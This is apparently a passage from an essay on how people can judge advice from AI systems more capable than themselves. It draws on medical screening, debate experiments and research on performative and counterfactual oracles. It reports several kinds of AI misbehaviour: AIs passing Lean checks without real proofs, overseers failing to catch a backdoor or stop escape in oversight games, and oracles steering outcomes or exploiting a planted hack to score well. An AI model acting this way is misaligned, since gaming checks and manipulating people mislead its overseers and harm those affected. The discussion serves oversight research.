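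Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the worked example, the veto makes 95 right answers wrong and corrects 30 wrong ones, so it would still be worthwhile if each correction prevented more than about 3.2 times as much harm as each new error caused. The radiologists in MASAI had an even stronger case for being able to veto recalls. The program gave its highest score to 3,800 scans, but screening found only 338 cancers in the whole group, so at least 91% of those scans led to no cancer diagnosis at screening.

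### Can people learn when to overrule?

In the typical experiment in the meta-analysis, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session without being told which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026, first posted December 2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that this makes people look worse than they need to. In their reanalysis, they found that participants received feedback on outcomes in only 10 of the 74 papers.

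With feedback, the pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did worse (g = −0.17), though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly people who have had a chance to learn which ones go with wrong answers.

This limits how far Vaccaro and colleagues' average generalises, because it mostly describes people who had no way to learn how good their adviser was. It doesn't follow that feedback would fix the problem. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways. In three datasets that recorded each decision, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals. Following it brings the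 pair's performance closer to the AI's, but to outperform the AI, people also have to learn where it fails.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from AI help. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the veto calculation.

Something like learning may have happened in MASAI, where AI support raised cancer detection by about 20% in the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists grew used to the program, and perhaps trusted it more as results came back from the women they recalled. But this feedback was one-sided, because radiologists soon hear about a cancer they caught by following a high score but may not hear for two years about one they missed by following a low score.

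A short run of good advice can also lead people to trust an adviser too much. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%. Real screening software makes far fewer mistakes than this invented AI, so these figures don't estimate the harm in a clinic.

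### A good score on the wrong target

Feedback also has to measure the right thing. Many American health systems use software to pick out patients who need extra care. In an audit that Sánchez summarises, Obermeyer and colleagues used data on 49,618 patients at an academic hospital to examine one such commercial program. Illness is hard to reduce to a single number, so the developers had used past spending as a proxy for it and trained the program to predict what each patient would cost.

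The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their illness warranted. When the researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted costs accurately, so anyone who compared its predictions with the next year's bills would have seen a good track record, and more data would only have made it look more certain. The mistake was a choice the developers had made long before. The doctors using the program could not have noticed it, because each saw only a few patients and a score.

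Training a model to predict the right thing isn't enough if nobody checks its accuracy. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### What comes from medicine and what from the gap in ability

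MASAI involved a long wait because tumours take time to grow, but an AI adviser's answers about computer code could be scored in seconds. MASAI also succeeded partly because its advice was easy to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as a possible reason why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested it directly. Proxy labels are a danger wherever the thing people care about is harder to record than something that usually goes with it, as is often the case in unemployment policy.

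The arithmetic of the veto applies to any adviser, whether the subject is medicine or hotel reviews. As the adviser becomes more accurate relative to the person using it, that person has to be more selective about overruling it but is less able to judge when to do so. But the advice to stop overruling depends on knowing that a, the adviser's accuracy, is 95% or 99% on the kind of question at hand. The Swedish researchers could measure how well a screening procedure worked because they applied it to tens of thousands of women and then waited. The finance minister will ask about payroll taxes only once, which isn't enough to measure the adviser's accuracy in that way.

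## How can advice be judged when nobody knows the right answer?

The minister's staff have no score for judging the oracle's advice, but the advice contains many separate claims, some of which they can check in seconds.

### Sorting questions by how people can check them

| How people can check the answer | Chess | Medicine | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, by machine | Is this six-piece endgame a win? | Is this dose below the limit for the patient's weight? | Do the costs in the plan add up? |
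| Later, by events | Who will win this game? | Will this woman find a lump before her next screening? | What will youth unemployment be in six years? |
| Only by a proxy | Was this middlegame move the best one? | Did the radiologist overlook a visible tumour? | Does the plan rest on good research? |
| Not at all | Would the opponent have fallen for a trap that the player never set? | Would the tumour that a surgeon removed have harmed the patient? | What would youth unemployment have been without the tax cut? |

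For the middlegame move, the proxy might be a stronger engine's evaluation, and for the overlooked tumour, it is other radiologists' opinions. Experts also usually check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty reviewers together for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. The best system solved nine. Expert judgments are a good proxy for correctness, but they are slow, and reviewers sometimes miss mistakes.

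Chess players mostly ask questions that a machine or the result of the game will settle. Doctors ask all four kinds of question. A minister mostly asks what difference a plan will make, which is the kind of question in the last row.

People can sometimes make a question easier to check. If the minister introduced the tax cut in half the country's regions, chosen at random, the other half would show roughly what happens without it. The mammography trial used this method. It would work less well here, because employers can move jobs across a regional border to collect the tax cut, which would distort the comparison.

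### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has gone furthest in making its answers checkable. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so an advisee can accept a theorem from a prover she neither understands nor trusts.

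OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that this now extends to a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and another 17 hours of AI work produced a version that Lean verified.

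Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, resolves the official prize problem. OpenAI's system proved C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. That resolves the prize problem but doesn't show whether a fluid with no outside force can break down, though someone who read only a headline might think it does.

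OpenAI made that condition plain, but a mismatch can be harder to see. In October 2026 its models produced a Lean-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which required knowing what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be, and the proof passed them.

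We can't yet rely on AI systems to do this part for us. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning in Lean, describes three wrong statements that an AI missed in several rounds of checking its own work. One used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle. The AI kept failing to prove the statements, and eventually a person found counterexamples. These mistakes came to light because the statements were false, but a statement that is true and merely weaker than intended can still be proved, so it would not be caught this way.

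Lean also carries more ordinary risks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, points out that Lean has had a bug in its logic and may have others, and that an AI may look for ways to pass the check without proving what it should. It recommends a series of tests for AI-written Lean code, which in many cases nobody had yet run systematically. The check is still very useful. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

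A formal proof can't settle most of what a minister wants to know. An oracle could prove that a payroll tax cut lowers unemployment in a model economy where employers respond to wages in a specified way. Even if Lean verified every line of the proof, the minister's staff would still have to find out whether real employers respond that way.

### When the answer key is wrong

When no formal proof is available, we can test an adviser on questions that experts have already answered, but this works only until the adviser becomes more reliable than the experts.

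For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. One problem concerns the size of the disturbances that form in a fluid as it flows over a flat plate. The researchers asked for numerical answers wherever they could, so that a program could compare them with the experts' answers and a model couldn't easily guess them.

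At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers took these back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case where they found an error, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

Suppose experts write an answer key to 100 problems and get five wrong, and a model makes two mistakes on other problems. The model will score 93, though the key is wrong in five of their seven disagreements. A perfect model would score 95, while one that repeated all five of the experts' mistakes and made none of its own would score 100. Once a model is more accurate than the key, a higher score may mean that it repeats more of the experts' mistakes.

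The physicists avoided this problem because they could redo a calculation when a disagreement gave them a reason to. But if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same flawed paper, their answers would have matched and probably nobody would have rechecked them.

Chandra and colleagues also stress that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory and decided what to ask of it. In their experience, AI agents were much weaker at choosing interesting problems, a task with no answer key, but the researchers had no way to quantify this.

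### Finding errors through contradictions

Some sets of answers can't all be right, whatever the truth is. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one number is wrong. We can know that before the tournament, though not which number is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for systems that outperform their testers. They adapted it from a way of testing ordinary software. A model f is consistent if

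P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are questions, P is a relation between them that people can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must then satisfy, so a single violation of Q proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. In the football example, P is that a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is that its probability of winning can't exceed its probability of surviving the group stage.

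They began with Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about who should win. The researchers transformed 200,000 such positions in these ways and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. Its estimate then fell to 0% after that move, which allowed White to force checkmate.

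A beginner can tell from such a contradiction that something is wrong, without knowing the best move. But these contradictions are rare, and random sampling finds them slowly. A program that deliberately searched for them found up to nine times as many large contradictions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on forecasting questions whose answers would not be known for years. The table shows the share of question sets with a strong contradiction, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

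| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation should add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as world-record times, can move in only one direction | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current systems. Still, GPT-4 improved greatly on the simpler checks and much less on the last one, which suggests harder checks may stay useful for longer.

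The method suits bail decisions especially well because nobody learns what a jailed suspect would have done if released. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were plainly better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one. The researchers also tested a model that predicted human rights violations from the facts of a case. When they paraphrased the fact that most influenced each prediction, half of the model's "no violation" predictions flipped.

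Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose an oracle gives a 0.9 probability that the tax cut will reduce youth unemployment and 0.1 that it won't. The probabilities add up to 1, as they should, but they would also add up to 1 if they were swapped, so the check can't distinguish a good forecast from its opposite.

The staff could set a more demanding test by asking for several related probabilities and checking that they agree. Say the oracle gives a 30% chance of a recession, and gives the plan a 20% chance of success if there is a recession and 60% if there isn't. The overall chance of success then has to be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 48%. If the oracle said 70% when asked directly, the staff have caught an error. If it said 48%, it may still have a coherent but mistaken picture of the economy. But because its answers tie the plan's prospects to the chance of a recession,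 the staff can at least compare its past recession forecasts with what happened.

Training a model to pass the checks may not make it more accurate either. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong contradictions between events and their negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This was one instruction tried on one old model, but it is some evidence that a model can improve on the test people use without becoming more coherent in general.

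### Letting a critic object

A contradiction check needs someone to think of the right pair of questions. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a capable AI looks for the weak points instead. One system gives an answer, another contests it, and a weaker judge decides. Proponents hope that checking one specific objection is much easier than checking the whole answer. Debate is the best-known method of scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker judges evaluate stronger systems.

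*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers knew the right answers from hidden tests and solutions, so they could score the judges.

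Judges were scored on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The last two columns of the table show, for a sample of transcripts, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

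| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

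The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but stayed clearly above zero. The last two differences could easily be chance. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions because the critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement.

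Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they advise people to measure whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. But measuring this requires questions with known answers, so the minister's staff couldn't do it for the question they care about.

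Debate also has to keep working as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or control a "Houdini". They used Elo ratings, as in chess, to relate skill at each game to a model's general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard.

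| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is hardly better than guessing, even though it is clearly the highest, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. In the other games, a player choosing at random almost never wins.

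These figures can also be used to estimate how well nested oversight would work, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, a game that favours neither side, a Guard beats an opponent rated 400 points higher about 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. Extra steps help when the game favours the Guard. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from curves fitted to single games and didn't run any chains of overseers, so the numbers are rough projections.

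More encouragingly, they found that in debates on a set of factual questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the result tells us little about questions that no judge can answer.

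### Human judges who already know what the AI thinks

In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues used people as judges and told them that the AI was usually, but not always, right. This is closer to the minister's position, because the staff will know what the oracle recommended before they check it.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, then again after talking to an AI whose initial answers were right on exactly three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options. This half did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, wasn't reliably higher.

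The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without scored 74%, both close to the AI's 75%. After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what people already believe. For example, a wrong answer about surgery may contain nine true statements, and someone who checks those nine can easily come away reassured.

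Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 of the others. The group was tiny, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, but its results suggest that the staff should form their own view before they read the oracle's.

When people in the first experiment did overrule a wrong AI, they had often caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

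### From known answers to unknown ones

People can find contradictions without knowing any answers, but researchers scored debate and the human judges on questions with known answers. The argument for trusting debate on other questions is that people often test a method on known cases and then use it on unknown ones. A shopkeeper, for example, tests a scale with standard weights and then uses it to weigh potatoes. Debate might work similarly, because a judge can check an objection without knowing the answer to the whole question. If the critic points out that the oracle's forecast counts the same new jobs twice, the staff can check whether it does. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could also reveal a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal, but they haven't tested this.

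The scale works because weight acts on it the same way whether or not anyone knows the weight. Questions with known answers may be less similar to questions without them. We often know an answer because the question was easy to check, and that may also have made the critic's objections easy to check. A wrong program fails on some particular input, but a wrong forecast about payroll taxes may depend on a judgement about employers that no single fact refutes. The proposer and the critic may also agree on a wrong forecast because they learned the same mistaken economics.

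Finding no error in an answer is different evidence from finding one, and its strength depends on how many wrong answers the method catches. Suppose an oracle is right on 750 of 1,000 questions, and debate leads the judge to reject 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 675 right answers and 50 wrong ones get through, so 93% of the answers that pass are right. If debate catches only 20% of the wrong answers on harder questions, 200 of them get through, and only 77% of the answers that pass are right. The staff would need to know which answers were wrong to tell which case they were in.

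Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by practising on questions whose answers they withhold from the judges, or by having judges assess forecasts now and checking those assessments once the outcomes are known. If debate caught nearly as many errors in five-year forecasts as in computer code, researchers would have good reason to trust it further. But nobody can run this test on questions that events never settle.

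A real error, by contrast, is an error on any kind of question. If the forecast does count the same jobs twice, the staff should send it back, whatever they think of the critic. The tax cut may still be a good idea. If the critic finds nothing, that should reassure the staff only to the extent that the critic was likely to find the kind of mistake they fear.

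## Can an adviser that only answers questions change what it predicts?

Even if the staff found every error in the oracle's forecast, the forecast could still change youth unemployment once employers heard about it. Doctors face a simpler version of this problem when they use predictions about patients to choose treatments, because the treatments change what happens to the patients.

### How a model can look better while patients do worse

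Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

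Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients with fast and slow tumours. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast tumours and makes no difference for slow ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

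AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 120 survive, 70 of them with slow tumours, and 80 die, 50 of them with fast tumours. For a model that only sorts patients into these two groups, the AUC is the average of 70/120 and 50/80, which is 0.60. Under the new policy, 100 survive, 70 of them with slow tumours, and 100 die, 70 of them with fast tumours, so the AUC is 0.70. The model looks more accurate because 20 more patients died, all from the group with the worse outlook.

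Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting, where it uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The hospital is invented, but doctors do use predictions this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help them.

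A falling AUC can be good news. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to each warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and this works, the low blood pressure never comes and the warnings look like false alarms. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then switch off something that was saving lives. In the simple setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

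| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

### What calibration can reveal

The hospital could also check calibration by comparing predicted survival rates with actual ones. The model was trained on data from years when everyone got radiotherapy, so it gives patients with fast tumours a 50% chance of survival. Only 30% of them now survive. That gap would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good or bad, since the sepsis model would have a gap too.

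Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. For the 50% prediction to stay right, half the patients with fast tumours must still survive. That can happen only if doctors treat them as before or if the treatment makes no difference to their survival. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems slightly too strong, because a model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts. If the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for slow tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

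Retraining the model removes the warning. On the new data, it would predict that 30% of patients with fast tumours survive, which is true as long as nobody treats them. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant and whose lungs have failed. The hospital has a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, but reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients die without it. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for them. If the machines later improve, nobody will find out whether they could save these patients.

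Even without AI, a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. When doctors predict that a patient in a coma won't recover and therefore withdraw life support, the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that this also makes it harder for doctors to learn from their mistakes, because a wrong prediction looks just like a right one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. That would help only if enough uninfluenced cases remained to learn from.

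A better test is a randomised trial in which only some hospitals or teams get the model. Researchers can also train models to predict what would happen under each treatment option. Predictions of survival with and without radiotherapy would have shown the hospital which patients to treat. But such models need data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

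The radiotherapy case doesn't depend on the model having an incentive to influence anyone. Its predictions were accurate for patients who got radiotherapy, and the hospital used them to decide who should get it. A minister could make the same mistake with an honest oracle. If it predicted that a training scheme's graduates in one region would probably stay unemployed, she might close the scheme there and then see the forecast come true.

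### When more than one forecast would come true

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if people acting on it changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model to the world, and using the model then changes that world. In the hospital, the prediction affected outcomes through doctors' decisions, but a public forecast can affect them just by being announced.

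Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI estimates the chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the paper announces a probability p, readers react, and the chance of a run becomes f(p). In their example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

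The last column of the table gives each announcement's expected squared error, a common measure of accuracy on which lower is better. The squared error is (p − 1)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
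| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A fixed point is an announcement that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This bank has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the paper announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, many of them rush to the bank and the chance is 90%. Across a thousand such banks, there would be about 100 runs if the paper always announced 10%, and about 900 if it always announced 90%. Its forecasts would be well calibrated in both cases.

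Whoever chooses between 10% and 90% therefore largely decides whether the bank survives, and no fact about the bank or rule of honesty settles which to choose. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of the researchers behind the bank example, argue in a post on the Alignment Forum that asking the oracle to pick the announcement that is better for people requires giving it good values. They note that people hoped to avoid this problem by building an oracle instead of an agent.

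There is a choice between accurate forecasts only when people react strongly enough to them. If a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than one point, exactly one forecast can prove accurate. Near 60%, each extra point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance that depositors will run on the bank, so 60% is a tipping point. If the paper started slightly below 60% and kept correcting its forecast to match what happened, it would end up at 10%, or at 90% if it started slightly above.

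### When training for accuracy rewards steering

An oracle that chose its announcement purely to minimise squared error would announce that a run was certain, rather than announcing 10% or 90%. A run would then follow 94.6% of the time, giving an expected error of 0.054, the lowest of any announcement. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalises false certainty much more severely, but the best announcement under it is still about 97%. Both measures reward a predictable outcome regardless of what happens to the depositors, and in this example the most predictable outcome is a run.

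Proper scoring rules are accuracy measures designed to give honest forecasters the best expected score, assuming that forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do affect events, there are situations for every strictly proper rule in which a dishonest forecast scores better, even when only one forecast would prove accurate. They also simulated 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, and scored forecasts by squared error. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and complete certainty in the wrong outcome gives about 1.4.

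For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But these rules penalise a mistake at one probability vastly more than the same mistake at another, so a model trained on them might forecast badly wherever the penalty is small. They also favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point (a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it). With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts this close to honest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gets a more hopeful result for yes-or-no questions by adding audits to the setup, for example of a bank's internal documents. A simple class of rules then removes the incentive to manipulate.

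Whether an oracle would learn to steer depends on how developers train it. If they try many announcements, see how people react to each, and reinforce whichever scores best, they reward the announcement that makes the world easiest to predict. They could instead only nudge each forecast towards what actually happened, treating the outcome as if the announcement hadn't affected it. A forecast of the bank's chance of failing would then drift down to 10% if it started at 50%, and climb to 90% if it started at 70%. Either way, the final forecast would match the actual chance of failure. This training doesn't favour one fixed point over another, but the starting forecast still determines whether the bank probably fails.

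Stuart Armstrong's simulations show that the nudging approach can fail badly. His oracle had to announce a prediction between −5 and 5, which affected the outcome, though the outcome could fall outside that range. It started with a random guess, then announced the average of everything it had seen, as if its announcements had no effect. The system had fixed points at −2 and 4. Above −2, reactions to the announcements pushed the average up towards 4, and below −2 they pushed it down. Of 1,000 runs, 69.3% settled at 4. The other 30.7% got stuck at −5, the lowest prediction allowed, while outcomes averaged −8. The oracle made larger errors after settling than while it was still learning.

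Armstrong also let an oracle try 101 possible announcements and keep the best. He had planted one that produced perfect accuracy, to represent hacking the test or tricking a person. The oracle found it and used it from then on. This shows that a search for accuracy won't avoid such an announcement, but it doesn't show how likely one is in real life, because Armstrong put it there.

Developers might train an oracle only on old records, where its forecasts can't affect the outcomes. Hudson and Treutlein explain that a model that reports its honest estimates and a model that maximises its score would then give the same answers throughout training. Developers couldn't tell from those answers which one they have until people start acting on the forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein think the honest model is somewhat more likely because it is simpler. Maximising the score takes an extra calculation that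 brings no benefit during training.

Within a training run, Scientist AI allows no feedback from the effects of the predictor's answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this rule even to choosing between saved versions of a model, because developers who keep the version whose forecasts came true most often may be selecting the one that best makes its forecasts come true. If several forecasts would prove accurate, a separate program chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. Somebody still has the power to decide how that choice is made, but they have to put the criteria in writing. In the bank example, the program would choose to announce 10%.

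### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the counterfactual oracle, which removes the incentive to influence people through its answers. It works as follows:

1. People ask a question whose answer an automatic system will later be able to check.
2. The oracle writes down its answer. A random device then decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everyone.
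3. If the answer is hidden, the automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
4. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers gains the oracle nothing, because it earns rewards only when it has no readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the answer.

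Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 with no prediction, the network learned to predict 6, and when people read that prediction, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. The only prediction for that company that would have been accurate after people read it was 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on the ones people read did not.

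The oracle's answer therefore describes what would happen if nobody read it. Reading the answer won't change an eclipse, but it can change whether a bank run happens, because depositors may react to the forecast. The answer can still be useful as a warning. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests asking for two forecasts, one that assumes nobody reads the answer and one that doesn't. A large gap between them shows that the answer itself could change the outcome.

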